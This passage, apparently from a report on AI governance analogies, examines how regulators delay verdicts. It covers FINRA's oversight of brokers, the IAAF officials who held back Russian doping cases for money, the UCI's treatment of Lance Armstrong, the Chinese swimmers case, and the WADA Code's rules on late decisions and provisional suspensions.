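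An approval rate of 100% doesn't prove that Nasdaq was protecting its fees, because volatile trading is a risk rather than an offence, and some of the 55 may have deserved approval. But a warning that never led to a refusal gave investors little protection, whatever Nasdaq's reasons. The SEC's timing also limits what supervision can achieve. It announced the penalty almost a year after the period it examined, when the 51 companies had already sold their shares. The penalty was about $157,000 per company.

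### Disciplining brokers

Deciding when to punish a broker can be harder than deciding when to delist a company. A broker's cheating doesn't show up in a public price, so someone has to investigate. Until the exchanges became ordinary companies, the brokers they policed also owned them.

The NYSE assigned particular companies' shares to trading firms called specialists, which had a duty to keep trading in those shares orderly. The exchange depended on these firms to run its market but was also responsible for catching them if they abused their position. Min and Jin cite a 2010 article by Nan Ellis, Lisa Fairchild and Harold Fletcher that presents the NYSE's response to specialist misconduct as an example of failed self-regulation.

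One answer is to separate the regulator from the business. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the NASD's successor, oversees brokers throughout the United States. It is a non-profit corporation, so it has no shareholders who would profit from more trading. *Designing a FINRA for Frontier AI* (Thomas, 2026) describes how FINRA works and proposes copying the model for AI. FINRA's board has 12 public governors, who can have no material business relationship with a member of the industry, and 10 industry governors. The industry funds FINRA. Its rules bind members with the force of law, and members can appeal its decisions to the SEC and then to a federal court.

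Brokers pay for their own regulator, much as bond issuers pay for their own ratings. But FINRA membership is compulsory, so a broker can't respond to a harsh verdict by taking its fees elsewhere, the threat General Motors used against the NYSE. Brokers can still press for leniency collectively, and the 10 industry governors represent them on the board, though they don't hold a majority.

### FINRA's record

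FINRA's critics think brokers still have too much influence over it. *A FINRA for AI?* (Kahn 2026) collects several of their complaints. Senator Elizabeth Warren has repeatedly accused FINRA of favouring the firms that fund it over small investors. Whistleblowers have said it does little about problem brokers at large firms. Brad Bennett, its former head of enforcement, has said that its fines are too low, and that some large firms find it cheaper to pay an occasional multimillion-dollar fine than to comply. If Bennett is right, even a prompt verdict would have little effect on such firms, because the fine would be too small.

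The complaint most relevant to delay concerns FINRA's power to label high-risk brokerage firms as "restricted", which warns investors to be careful. SLCG Economic Consulting found that FINRA labelled no firms in its first year with this power. Using public records of customer complaints, regulatory action and links to brokers from expelled firms, SLCG identified at least 13 firms that it thought should have received the label.

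This finding should be treated with caution because SLCG advises law firms that work on securities cases and applied its own criteria. A public warning could ruin a small firm, so FINRA had reason to be sure of its facts before using the label, as an exchange does before removing a company. FINRA may also have needed time to start using a new power. Still, if even a few of the 13 firms qualified, it is hard to explain why FINRA labeled none, and the people who dealt with those firms in the meantime had no warning. As with a late downgrade, the default was to leave things as they were, so a firm traded without the label until FINRA decided otherwise.

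FINRA's defenders mainly point to its incentives. Thomas argues that members of a self-regulatory organisation want it to scrutinise their rivals, and that a supervised regulator has reason to act before its supervisor steps in. The SEC can write or delete rules for the organisations it supervises. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission has less power over the body that sets reliability standards for the electricity grid. It can order that body to propose a standard on a particular subject, but can't impose consequences for an inadequate response.

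The argument is plausible, but it depends on the supervisor being willing to act. Thomas himself notes that the SEC rarely edits the rules of the bodies it supervises. He also expects that, without outside pressure, a self-regulatory organisation would write one set of rules that satisfied the law and then stop. Rivalry between members does not help when they all benefit from the same leniency.

### Whether a private body may give the verdict

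FINRA also faces a challenge to its existence. In 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation filed a brief in *Kielczewski v. SEC* arguing that FINRA violates the Appointments Clause of the US Constitution. The clause sets out how the government's officers get their posts, usually by presidential nomination and Senate confirmation. Zac Morgan, a lawyer at the foundation, argues in *One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (2026) that FINRA examines firms, writes regulations and enforces federal law, yet nobody appointed its officials in the way the Constitution requires for people with that much power.

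The dispute is over whether FINRA exercises government power itself or only helps the SEC to exercise it. The SEC can approve or reject FINRA's rules and hear appeals, which supports the second view. Thomas points out that courts require government approval before a self-regulatory organisation's rules can take effect. Morgan objects that the president cannot remove FINRA's governors, but Thomas sees this as an advantage. The president can now remove the heads of independent agencies at will, so FINRA's private board may be better protected from political pressure than the SEC is.

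Exchanges may be safer than FINRA from this kind of challenge when they remove companies. Min and Jin quote a 1990 decision in which a federal appeals court said that an exchange uses authority delegated by the government when it disciplines its members, but not when it removes a listed company. A ruling against FINRA could therefore force changes in how the United States polices its brokers while leaving the exchanges free to decide which companies to keep listed.

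## World athletics and the doping cases held back for money

Between 2011 and 2014, senior officials at the International Association of Athletics Federations (IAAF, now World Athletics), the sport's world governing body, held back doping cases against leading Russian runners and race walkers in exchange for money. They were paid directly for the delay, whereas rating agencies and stock exchanges gain from delay indirectly, through fees they keep.

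A German television documentary exposed the affair in December 2014, and the World Anti-Doping Agency (WADA), which oversees drug testing in sport, appointed an independent commission to investigate. *The Independent Commission Report #1* (Pound, McLaren and Younger, 2015) reviewed the files of 16 athletes. *The Independent Commission Report #2* (Pound, McLaren and Younger, 2016) reconstructed what had happened inside the IAAF.

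### The athlete biological passport

Red blood cells carry oxygen, so an endurance athlete with more of them can hold a faster pace for longer. Athletes cheat by injecting erythropoietin (EPO), a hormone that makes the body produce red cells, or by storing their own blood and putting it back before a race. Laboratories have had a urine test for EPO since 2000, but it can detect the drug for only a few days after a dose.

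The athlete biological passport is a record of an athlete's blood values over several years, which testers use to detect the effects of doping instead of the drug itself. The values are chiefly haemoglobin (the protein that carries oxygen) and the share of red cells that are newly made. When an athlete stops taking EPO, haemoglobin stays high for a while but the body makes few new red cells, which is an unusual combination. Software calculates each athlete's expected range and flags values that would be very rare in a clean athlete.

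Scientists agreed on the method at the end of 2007, and WADA published the rules for it in December 2009. Lawyers remained unsure whether a case could succeed until April 2011, when the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), the final court for most sporting disputes, published its first passport ruling. The IAAF opened its first passport case that month. According to Pound and colleagues, Russian coaches were skilled at evading urine tests but slow to see what the passport could do. In a secret recording, one of them said they had begun to understand it only in spring 2012.

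A passport case in athletics went through six steps:

1. The software flags a profile, and the IAAF sends it to experts.
2. Three experts review it. If all three think doping is likely, the IAAF prepares a notice.
3. The notice goes to the athlete's national federation, which passes it on.
4. The athlete confesses or offers an explanation, which the experts consider.
5. The national federation holds disciplinary proceedings and decides on a ban.
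6. The IAAF accepts that decision or appeals to the CAS.

Unless provisionally suspended, an athlete could compete while the case was pending. An official who wanted to help could therefore do so without anyone having to declare a doped athlete clean. The official could leave a flagged profile in the queue, ask the experts to review it again, give the notice to someone who would lose it, or fail to follow up with the national federation.

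### Twenty-three names

In November 2011 Lamine Diack, the IAAF's president, put his personal legal adviser, Habib Cissé, in charge of the Russian passport cases. Cissé had no experience managing doping cases, and the commission knew of no other country whose cases had a special manager. On November 18 Cissé asked the anti-doping department for a list of Russians with suspicious profiles, and staff sent 23 names to his private email address.

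Two days later Cissé flew to Moscow and gave the information to Valentin Balakhnichev, who was both president of the Russian athletics federation and treasurer of the IAAF. Balakhnichev later admitted to investigators that he had received it. The Russian federation, which was supposed to discipline these athletes, now knew which of its stars were in danger before the IAAF had formally accused them.

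### What Shobukhova paid for

Liliya Shobukhova won the Chicago marathon three years running and the London marathon once, and earned up to $1.5 million between 2009 and 2011. By December 7, 2011, the three experts had concluded that she was probably doping. One thought two of her haemoglobin readings were so high that doctors should have treated them as an emergency.

Later that month Alexei Melnikov, a senior Russian coach, told her she was on the list and could be taken off it for €150,000. In January 2012 she and her husband carried $190,000 in cash to Moscow. In June Melnikov asked for €300,000 more so that she could run at the London Olympics. The couple made two more trips, carrying $192,000 in June and $187,000 in July.

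Much of this account comes from the couple, but other evidence supports it. *Decision Number 02/2016* (Beloff, Kawamura and Murray, 2016), the ruling of the IAAF's ethics commission, lists the undisputed facts. The couple withdrew $320,000 from their bank between December 2011 and June 2012. That is less than the $569,000 they say they paid, though they also kept cash in a safe deposit box. IAAF expense records place Cissé in Moscow around the time of the January, June and July payments.

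On June 12, 2012, the IAAF's anti-doping department finally prepared a notice of Shobukhova's case. Cissé delivered it to the Russian federation by hand, which was not normal procedure, and the notice never reached her. Gabriel Dollé, who ran the department, could have suspended her provisionally but did not. She started the Olympic marathon in August but dropped out, then came fourth in Chicago in October. That December, Dollé asked a doctor on his staff, Pierre-Yves Garnier, to have the experts review the unanimous verdict in her case again. Garnier refused.

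Some of the later delay had less effect on the sport because Shobukhova was pregnant by the end of 2012 and did not race in 2013. By March 2014 the anti-doping staff were pressing hard for a decision, and the people she had paid could no longer hold the case back. She asked for her money back, and a Singapore company called Black Tidings sent her husband €300,000. The bank's confirmation was emailed to Balakhnichev, who forwarded it to Melnikov, who forwarded it to her. These emails are strong evidence that both men were involved in the scheme.

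She had paid to have the case covered up, but the payment only delayed her suspension. The Russian federation suspended her on April 9, 2014, which was 854 days after the experts' verdict.

A Turkish case shows how a fixed deadline can defeat this kind of scheme. Asli Cakir Alptekin won the 1,500 metres in London with an abnormal biological passport. Pound and colleagues found that Diack's son Papa Massata, a marketing consultant to the IAAF, asked her representatives for €650,000, came down to €350,000, and eventually took €35,000 in cash, but the case went ahead. When a Turkish panel cleared her in December 2013, a second son, Khalil, offered to ensure the IAAF did not appeal. The IAAF only had to do nothing until the deadline, February 12, 2014. Its lawyer, Huw Roberts, filed the appeal that day.

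### The London Olympics and the silence afterwards

In 2014 the Russian sports ministry gave WADA the names of 14 athletes whose biological passports the IAAF had found abnormal before the London Games. Four had received timely punishments. The other ten got late notices. Six of those ten competed in London, and two won medals.

The case files show one gap between the experts' last dated report and the notice, and another between the notice and the IAAF's next letter asking the Russian federation about the case.

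| Athlete | London 2012 | Days from report to notice | Days from notice to next letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liliya Shobukhova | Marathon, dropped out | 188 | 174 |
| Olga Kaniskina | 20 km walk, silver medal | 85 | 602 |
| Valeriy Borchin | 20 km walk, collapsed near the finish | 85 | 624 |
| Vladimir Kanaykin | 20 km walk, disqualified | 159 | 570 |

For the three walkers, the shorter gap mattered more because it covered the Olympics. They accepted voluntary suspensions in the last three months of 2012, so they could not race during the long silence that followed, though it postponed their formal bans and any decision about their past results. Borchin's notice may also have been late for a better reason, since one of his three experts wanted more tests before the IAAF opened a case.

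The delay came earlier in the case of Sergey Kirdyapkin, who won the 50 km walk. The IAAF had collected ten of his eleven abnormal samples before the Games. His haemoglobin had risen by almost 30 grams per litre in less than a month that spring, but the dated expert reports on him are from October and November. His case would not look late if the delay were measured from those reports.

Low-ranking Russian athletes often accepted their bans within days, while cases against stars took months or years. Differences in science or procedure cannot explain this, because both were the same for the two groups. Punishing the low-ranking athletes promptly also made the Russian federation look diligent.

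The IAAF began to press the Russian federation about the walkers in May and June 2014, soon after Shobukhova's allegations reached its ethics commission. On July 29 the IAAF referred several cases directly to the CAS. Russia's anti-doping agency then took them over, and in January 2015 it banned a fifth walker, Sergey Bakulin, 175 days after the referral. The Russian federation had previously left his case unresolved for 587 days.

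Losing control of a case, or the threat of losing it, seems to have led to a decision, although the documentary came out in the same period and must have added pressure. The Russian agency was also lenient, banning the walkers but letting some of their results from 2011 and 2012 stand, including Kirdyapkin's Olympic gold and Kaniskina's silver, and the IAAF had to appeal. The World Anti-Doping Code has its own rule against late decisions, which later came up in disputes in cycling and swimming.

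### Keeping the Moscow championships clean

Bribes were only part of the reason for the delay. The IAAF was due to hold its world championships in Moscow in August 2013, and a series of bans on Russian athletes would have embarrassed the hosts, broadcasters and sponsors. According to press reports, Diack told French investigators that the suspensions had to wait until after the championships and that losing the television and marketing rights would have been a catastrophe.

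At about the time the payments began, the IAAF had a $6 million problem with the Russian television rights. Papa Massata Diack, Cissé and the IAAF's general secretary met Balakhnichev in a Moscow hotel in 2012 to discuss it. Papa Massata Diack also brought in a $25 million sponsorship from VTB, a Russian bank. Pound and colleagues lacked the information to say whether these deals were connected to the doping cases, and they recommended a forensic audit. The VTB sponsorship was worth more than 40 times what Shobukhova paid, and the money went to the federation, so even an official who was not corrupt could want to protect it.

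On July 19, 2013, Nick Davies, the IAAF's deputy secretary general and head of communications, emailed Papa Massata Diack about limiting bad publicity in Moscow. He thought the Russians with outstanding doping cases should not compete, but that if they stayed away, "we might as well wait until the event is over to announce them". He also raised the option of announcing one or two of the cases alongside those of athletes from other countries.

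Davies later said that he was only brainstorming, that nobody carried out the plan, and that he never received any payment connected with the scandal. The commission did not accept the brainstorming explanation, because the email asked for strict secrecy and set out a detailed plan. Even by Davies's account, a press officer doing his ordinary job had considered timing doping announcements to suit an event.

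In January 2013 Roberts asked Diack about six stalled cases, and Diack confirmed that there was an agreement not to proceed with them. Roberts offered to resign, but Diack talked him out of it by promising that the athletes would not compete and that the IAAF would eventually deal with the cases. By July there were nine stalled cases, and Roberts said he would not attend the championships if any of the nine athletes took part.

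None of these athletes competed. Some had been due to but withdrew, one of them with an announced injury. The championships went ahead without the headlines that their bans would have caused, and the cases stayed open. Roberts finally resigned in January 2014.

In the two-threshold model, a bribe and a sponsorship both raise b, what the decider loses by acting, but they call for different safeguards. Criminal law and audits of officials' bank accounts can deter a bribe, but they don't affect an honest official who worries that a scandal will ruin the federation's biggest event. The commission thought many more IAAF staff knew about the Russian problem than the IAAF admitted, and that nobody had wanted to confront Russia.

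### A department with too much to do

Some cases were late because the IAAF took on more work than its staff could handle. At the 2011 world championships in South Korea it took blood from every competitor, about 1,880 tests. By the end of that year it had 186 flagged passports, and WADA thought the department was not equipped to deal with so many. The IAAF added to the delays by preparing a full set of documents for all three experts in every case, which WADA considered a waste of time. Experts sometimes disagreed or wanted another sample, and a useful sample might have to wait for the athlete's next season.

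The commission found no grounds to suspect extortion in eight of the 16 cases it examined, although some of the notices in those cases had also been late. It also rejected press claims that the IAAF should have punished athletes for odd blood values recorded before 2009, because no such case could have succeeded without the passport rules.

A genuine backlog also helps a corrupt official hide deliberate delays. Until September 2012, WADA could see athletes' passports in its database but could not tell which were abnormal or whether an expert had reviewed them. It then installed software that automatically alerted it to abnormal passports. By November it had found 161 with no sign of proper follow-up, and it asked for a meeting. Dollé replied that his department's agenda was full. The meeting took place in January 2013. WADA could now see the delays but could not end them, and its difficulties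 with Dollé continued until he left in September 2014.

The total number of bans would not have revealed the problem either. In 2012 the IAAF punished 19 athletes on passport evidence alone, more than all other anti-doping organisations combined. That same year, its president's adviser was holding back the most important Russian cases.

### The rulings

On January 7, 2016, the IAAF's ethics commission banned Balakhnichev, Melnikov and Papa Massata Diack from the sport for life and Dollé for five years. All four could appeal to the CAS. Because the charges against the first three amounted to blackmail, Beloff and colleagues required proof beyond reasonable doubt. They also weighed the evidence themselves, declining to rely on the WADA commission's conclusions where they could not see the underlying evidence. After listening to one recording, they disagreed with the commission's claim that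 Melnikov had confessed to doping offences.

The ethics commission took 21 months to rule on the complaint. Sean Wallace-Jones, an IAAF road-running manager, had filed it in April 2014 after Shobukhova's agent told him about the payments.

French prosecutors had powers that neither commission had. On September 16, 2020, a Paris court convicted Lamine Diack of corruption, sentenced him to four years in prison, two of them suspended, and fined him the maximum of €500,000 (DW's *Former IAAF head Diack convicted of corruption* (2020)). The Moscow Times' *Former Athletics Chief Guilty of Russian Doping Corruption* (2020) reported that the scheme covered 23 Russian athletes and Papa Massata Diack and Dollé also received prison terms. The court acquitted Lamine Diack of a money laundering charge, according to Firstpost's *Former IAAF president Lamine Diack sentenced to two years in prison* (2020).

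DW's *Ex-head of World Athletics Lamine Diack dies* (2021) puts the hush money at €3.2 million, while Sports Mole's *Lamine Diack sentenced to four years in prison for corruption* (2020) gives the amount in the charges as €3.45 million. The court also found that Diack had taken Russian money for a Senegalese election campaign. He said he would appeal at once (The 42, 2020), and he died the following year.

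The court's account goes well beyond what the WADA commission could establish, in large part because a prosecutor could seize records and question suspects. In 2015 Pound and colleagues wrote that there was generally too little evidence to attribute the delays to payments. Few athletes would talk to them, and Kaniskina, who did, denied that anyone had asked her for money. In their second report, Shobukhova was still the only fully documented Russian example.

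In its reply to the second report, IAAF (2016) quoted its new president, Sebastian Coe, as saying that every affected case had ended in a long ban. That is some comfort, but a ban in 2014 came too late for anyone who had lost a place in a 2012 Olympic final.

### Taking the cases out of the president's reach

The best evidence of improvement comes from a change the IAAF made in December 2014, after Dollé's departure. It hired a unit attached to the WADA-accredited laboratory in Montreal to manage its blood passports. An official there reviews each passport without knowing whose it is and sends every abnormal one to an independent expert without delay. Pound and colleagues wrote in their second report that WADA's experts had found the IAAF's passport programme to be among the most responsive in sport since January 2015. WADA stopped treating it as a top priority for monitoring.

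So this part of the process became faster. Anonymity probably helped, because a reviewer who sees only a code number can't favour an Olympic champion. But the IAAF had also lost the director who obstructed WADA, and the sport was under scrutiny after the documentary. The experts also thought that delays in sending passports for review had become more reasonable from 2013, before the change. This makes it hard to say how much of the improvement the new system caused.

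Anonymous review also covers only the first two of the six steps. The experts in Shobukhova's case had reached their verdict by early December 2011, and almost all of the delay came afterwards, when officials had to know her name to notify and charge her. To protect those later steps, the commission recommended separating the IAAF's anti-doping work completely from its politics and business, funding that work adequately, and protecting staff who report misconduct.

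In 2017 athletics set up a separate body for such cases, the Athletics Integrity Unit. This should prevent the most direct form of delay, in which a president puts his own lawyer in charge of the files. But a federation that funds the body policing it can still delay cases more subtly by leaving that body short of staff, much as S&P's small surveillance team slowed its downgrades.

A large number of bans would not prove that the unit is fast, since the IAAF led the world in passport bans in 2012. A better test would compare how long cases against champions and cases against unknown athletes spend at each step. The proven gain in speed was in the review of blood passports, and it came two years before the unit existed.

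## Cycling, swimming and the right to appeal a missing decision

The Diack affair left bank transfers and emails as evidence, but most suspicions about sports bodies have no such records behind them. Investigators who examined how cycling officials had treated Lance Armstrong, and how China had treated 23 of its swimmers, found that rules had been broken in both cases but found no proof that anyone had paid for a favour. People still disagree about the officials' motives, so a safeguard for such cases has to work whatever the motive was.

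### The backdated prescription

In 1999 the Union Cycliste Internationale (UCI), cycling's world governing body, both promoted the sport and policed doping in it. A scandal around the Festina team had badly damaged cycling's image the year before. Lance Armstrong, an American who had recovered from cancer, won that year's Tour de France and became a global star.

*Report to the President of the Union Cycliste Internationale* (Marty, Nicholson and Haas, 2015) sets out the findings of an independent commission appointed by the UCI. Armstrong gave 15 samples during the 1999 race, and four contained corticosteroids, anti-inflammatory drugs that riders could use only in certain forms and for medical reasons. He declared no medicines on his form on July 4, the day of the first positive test. The UCI's rules required officials to punish a rider who tested positive for a drug he had not declared,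 "even when he produces a medical certificate after the test".

According to witnesses, senior UCI officials contacted Armstrong's entourage soon after they learned of the results and advised it to produce a certificate. The UCI then received a prescription for a cream, dated July 3 but written in the past tense, and took no action against Armstrong. He later admitted that he had used the drug to improve his performance. He received no doping ban until 2012, when the US Anti-Doping Agency (USADA) banned him for life.

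Other riders benefited as well as Armstrong. Twenty-six riders tested positive for corticosteroids in that Tour, and the UCI accepted a medical certificate from each. It had also accepted a backdated certificate from Laurent Brochard, the 1997 world champion. Hein Verbruggen, the UCI's president, asked what difference it made whether a certificate came before or after the test. The UCI's lawyer argued that nobody should apply the rule so blindly that it produced an injustice.

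Marty and colleagues replied that the UCI should then have changed the rule. This is a good answer, because officials who keep a strict rule but waive it case by case can choose whom to spare.

### Donations and a narrow inquiry

The most serious allegation was that Armstrong had bought the UCI's silence. Two former teammates swore he had told them that he tested positive for EPO at the 2001 Tour de Suisse and made the result disappear. One of them said this was part of a financial deal with Verbruggen.

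The laboratory's records contradict this story. It needed a score of 80% to declare a sample positive, and Armstrong's highest was 75.1%. The laboratory called two of his samples strongly suspicious but reported them as negative, so the UCI had no positive result to hide. Armstrong gave the UCI $25,000 for anti-doping work in May 2002, almost a year after the race. In early 2005 he agreed to give another $100,000, which he paid in January 2007. Marty and colleagues found no evidence that either payment was corrupt, but they thought the UCI was unwise to take money from a rider suspected of doping.

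The commission had stronger evidence about how the UCI responded to a later accusation. In August 2005 the French newspaper *L'Équipe* reported that new tests on Armstrong's samples from 1999 had found EPO. The UCI publicly appointed a Dutch lawyer, Emile Vrijman, to carry out a comprehensive and independent inquiry. The UCI's new president, Pat McQuaid, privately told Vrijman to restrict it to the procedural irregularities behind the newspaper's story. The UCI and Armstrong's team then helped draft the report. The commission concluded that the UCI had never intended the report to be independent.

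The UCI also changed a rule for Armstrong. When he came out of retirement in 2008, he had to be available for drug tests for six months before he could race, which would have kept him out of an Australian event in January 2009. McQuaid refused him an exemption on October 2, then told his staff on the morning of October 6 that Armstrong could ride. Later that day, Armstrong agreed to ride in the Tour of Ireland, where McQuaid's brother was project director. He rode there without a fee, although larger races would have paid him about $1 million. The UCI later cut the required testing period from six months to four. Marty and colleagues found no direct evidence of a bargain.

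Both sides claimed support from these findings. Verbruggen said he saw "no indication of corruption", according to Cyclingnews' *CIRC finds no proof of UCI corruption but questions linger over governance*. USADA's chief executive disagreed, writing in *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart* that greed, power and profit had motivated the UCI's leaders. Marty and colleagues took a middle position. They thought the leaders had put the sport's reputation first, but did not suggest that they had knowingly let riders go on doping.

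The dispute matters less than it seems, because losing a star is bad for both an official who wants money and one who sincerely believes he is saving cycling.

### Twenty-three swimmers cleared in private

In the first three days of 2021, 23 Chinese swimmers tested positive for trimetazidine, a banned heart drug. China's anti-doping agency, CHINADA, blamed a contaminated hotel kitchen and brought no charges, although nobody found out how the drug had got there. Two of the swimmers, Zhang Yufei and Wang Shun, won gold medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer. Swimming World noted that the public didn't hear about the tests until 2024, more than two and a half years after the Games.

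CHINADA's failure differed from the IAAF's silence over its Russian cases because CHINADA did reach a verdict. It cleared the swimmers without ever suspending them and kept the matter private. After that, only another body with a right of appeal could have put the evidence before an independent court. WADA reviewed the file in 2021 and chose not to appeal.

Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case* reports how WADA's general counsel later explained that choice. To win at the Court of Arbitration for Sport (CAS), WADA would have had to show that the swimmers had failed to prove that contamination was more likely than not. Its outside lawyers advised that it would lose.

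That is a reasonable test for deciding whether to spend money on a lawsuit. But even if the appeal had failed, independent judges would have examined a finding that depended on an unexplained source. However, an appeal would also have put 23 people who may well have been innocent through another hearing in an Olympic year.

After the disclosure, WADA appointed Eric Cottier, a Swiss prosecutor, to review its conduct. WADA's *Case of the 23 swimmers who tested positive for trimetazidine* (2024) lists his two questions: whether WADA had shown bias towards China or acted improperly, and whether its decision not to appeal was reasonable. He found no bias and called the decision reasonable.

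Cottier found that CHINADA had broken the rules by clearing the swimmers without provisional suspensions, according to Swimming World's *Final Report on Chinese Doping Cases Casts Blame on CHINADA*. He also criticised WADA, which had hired him, for not challenging CHINADA about its procedure. ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* reported that he found WADA's silence on this "curious".

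But neither of his questions covered whether the swimmers had taken the drug deliberately. In *Statement from USADA CEO Travis T. Tygart on WADA’s Full Cottier Report*, Tygart called for a new investigation in which neutral outsiders would choose both the investigator and the scope. The experience with Vrijman supports him on that point. Tygart is not neutral either, since his agency polices the swimmers' American rivals.

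### Suspending before deciding

WADA writes the World Anti-Doping Code, which national agencies and sports federations adopt as their own rules. For most of the more serious drugs, including trimetazidine, the *2027 World Anti-Doping Code* (2026), which takes effect on January 1, 2027, requires a provisional suspension as soon as an agency notifies an athlete of a positive test. For "specified" substances, which athletes are more likely to have taken for innocent reasons, agencies may choose whether to suspend.

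This gives the athlete a reason to want a quick hearing, much as suspending a company's shares during an appeal does for the company. A federation that wants its star back has the same reason to hurry.

The athlete can have the suspension lifted by showing that the case is likely to end without a ban, for instance because contaminated food was to blame. The Code defines "likely" as somewhat less than an even chance but much more than a mere possibility. The Chinese swimmers might still have reached Tokyo under this standard, but each would first have needed a formal decision to lift the suspension, supported by concrete evidence, and WADA could have appealed that decision.

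The duty to publish is weaker. An agency must publish a violation within 20 days after the decision becomes final. It may name the athlete earlier, once it has given notice of the case, but does not have to. If the athlete is found not to be at fault, the agency generally needs the athlete's consent to publish anything. This protects innocent people, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether an agency clears its own champions too readily.

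The 2027 Code partly addresses this by requiring agencies to list every no-fault decision each year, with the sport, the drug and whether anyone appealed, but no names. Twenty-three entries listing swimming and trimetazidine would have attracted attention. But the list covers only decisions that find an athlete not at fault, so an agency that never opened a formal case might argue that it had nothing to list.

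### When silence counts as an acquittal

Normally a body can appeal only against a decision, so a national agency could protect an athlete by never deciding. The Code's article on late decisions closes this gap:

1. WADA sets the agency a reasonable deadline for deciding whether the athlete broke the rules.
2. If the agency misses it, WADA may go directly to CAS, as if the agency had found no violation.
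3. CAS hears the case. If it thinks WADA acted reasonably, the agency must pay WADA's costs.

This deemed verdict counts silence as "not crossed", but it doesn't reward the agency for staying silent. It helps WADA by creating an acquittal that WADA can appeal. If silence counted as guilt instead, athletes would be banned because someone else was slow.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a star is worth $100,000 a month to a federation while he competes, and that the national agency wants to help. Without the article, the agency can withhold its decision, and the federation earns $1.2 million a year for as long as nobody forces one. With the article, if WADA sets a three-month deadline, the federation earns $300,000 before the case moves towards the court. If the agency had openly acquitted him on the first day, WADA could have appealed at once, so the agency gains at most three months by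 staying silent. It then loses control of the case and may have to pay WADA's lawyers.

If the star is also under provisional suspension, the federation earns nothing from him during those three months. The article limits how long the federation can put off a decision, and the suspension removes most of what it could gain by waiting.

The case of the Russian figure skater Kamila Valieva shows what happens when the suspension fails. She tested positive for trimetazidine at 15 and helped Russia win the team event at the 2022 Winter Olympics in Beijing before anyone announced her test result. The dates come mainly from CAS.

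| Date | Event | Days since the sample |
|---|---|---|
| December 25, 2021 | Valieva gives the sample at the Russian championships | 0 |
| February 8, 2022 | Russia's anti-doping agency, RUSADA, notifies and suspends her | 45 |
| February 9, 2022 | A RUSADA disciplinary committee lifts the suspension | 46 |
| February 17, 2022 | CAS rejects appeals against lifting it | 54 |
| November 4, 2022 | The deadline for a Russian decision passes | 314 |
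| November 8, 2022 | WADA takes the missing decision to CAS | 318 |

Valieva was free to skate for the nine months between the lifting of her suspension and WADA's filing. RUSADA then ruled that she was not at fault, and by late February 2023 WADA had appealed that decision too, according to Michigan Public (2023). The International Skating Union, the sport's world federation, also appealed. In January 2024 CAS banned her for four years. WADA's filing probably helped produce a Russian verdict, but it came nine months after the notice, and skaters from other countries were still waiting for their team medals.

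Valieva's case is the clearest public example of WADA using the article, and there seems to be no published count of the others. A low count would be hard to interpret, because agencies might be deciding on time for fear of the article, or WADA might be reluctant to use it.

A slower Russian case suggests the article doesn't protect against every long wait. RUSADA notified Mikhail Chekmaryev, a Paralympic athlete, of a possible violation in July 2021 and dropped the case 715 days later. CAS's *WADA v. RUSADA & Mikhail Chekmaryev* records that WADA appealed the following month, once it had an explicit decision to challenge.

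### What the 2027 Code changes

The 2027 Code leaves the article on late decisions almost unchanged. New Zealand's version of the current rule, in the Sport Integrity Commission's *Results Management*, applies when a tribunal fails to give "a decision". The 2027 Code says "an appealable decision", which should make it harder to meet a deadline with an informal letter. It still sets no fixed period, because WADA considers cases too varied. WADA must also let the agency explain the delay before appealing.

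The larger change is a new article covering agencies that want to drop a case after a positive test. The agency must notify the athlete, impose any mandatory suspension and ask an Independent Review Expert whether there are compelling reasons to depart from the normal process. It must send copies of its request to WADA and everyone else who could appeal. The expert gives a written opinion, and the agency then issues a written decision that WADA and the others can appeal to CAS.

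The Code's example of a suitable case is one in which several athletes have probably consumed something from the same contaminated source. The example doesn't mention China, but it plainly resembles the Chinese case. WADA had set up a working group to turn Cottier's findings into reforms, and *Working Group Cottier Report Implementation* (2024), published by WADA, reports that the agency's executive committee unanimously approved the group's recommendations.

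The agency may ignore the expert's advice. But if it does and CAS later finds a violation, the agency must pay the appellants' costs and may face proceedings for breaking the Code. The new article therefore makes a quiet acquittal riskier, though these consequences still depend on somebody appealing.

### A watchdog with funders

WADA has interests of its own. Governments and the sports movement hold equal numbers of seats on its board and jointly fund it, so an appeal by WADA can embarrass a government or federation that helps run and fund it.

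The United States has shown how much pressure a funder can apply. It withheld $3.6 million from WADA in 2024, $3.8 million in 2025 and $4.0 million in 2026, partly over the Chinese swimmers and partly over WADA's earlier response to Russian doping. *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (Mile A Minute, 2026) puts the debt at $11,425,221. The Olympic movement matches what governments pay, so WADA could lose up to twice that amount. WADA has already cut research and left posts vacant. *WADA President Says Doping-Free Sport Does Not Exist* (Carveth, 2026) reports that WADA's risk committee now considers finances the agency's biggest risk.

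The American protest might make WADA less willing to let a doubtful acquittal stand, but it could also make WADA afraid to displease whichever government pays most. A watchdog needs funding that no single party can withhold over a verdict it dislikes.

WADA has nevertheless acted against American interests during the dispute. The US sprinter Erriyon Knighton tested positive for a steroid in March 2024, and a US tribunal blamed contaminated oxtail. USADA had criticised WADA for accepting the Chinese explanation, but it accepted this one. *US sprinter Knighton loses appeal, four-year ban upheld* (张, 2026) reports that WADA and World Athletics appealed separately and that CAS imposed a four-year ban. Switzerland's highest court rejected Knighton's challenge to the ban in December 2026.

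World Athletics reached the same view as WADA without having such a quarrel with the United States, which weakens the suspicion that WADA was retaliating. The first body's impartiality matters less when a second body has a right of appeal, hears about the case in time and has different interests.

### Handing the testing to someone else

Sports federations have also tried to remove the conflict by moving drug testing to separate bodies. Cycling's federation, the UCI, turned its anti-doping unit into a foundation in 2008. Marty and colleagues found that UCI leaders kept interfering in its work until new leaders took over in 2013. The new arrangement split tasks between several offices and slowed the flow of information between them.

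The International Testing Agency (ITA) now runs testing for many federations and for the Olympics. This makes it harder for a federation's president to hold back a file, but the ITA is not fully separate from the organizations it serves. A WADA-appointed panel vets the ITA's chair, and minutes of its December 2024 meeting show that the International Olympic Committee, an ITA customer, had a representative on the ITA's board. In November 2026 WADA's board addressed another conflict of interest when it approved limits on the role of host countries' agencies in planning tests and choosing which athletes to test at their own Games.

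A federation that pays for outside testing may still choose the laboratory and the tests. Marty and colleagues found that federations often sent samples to the cheapest laboratory and ordered only the standard tests, even when other laboratories could detect more. An independent laboratory can therefore honestly and promptly report a negative result for an athlete who had doped, because nobody paid it to test for the drug the athlete took.

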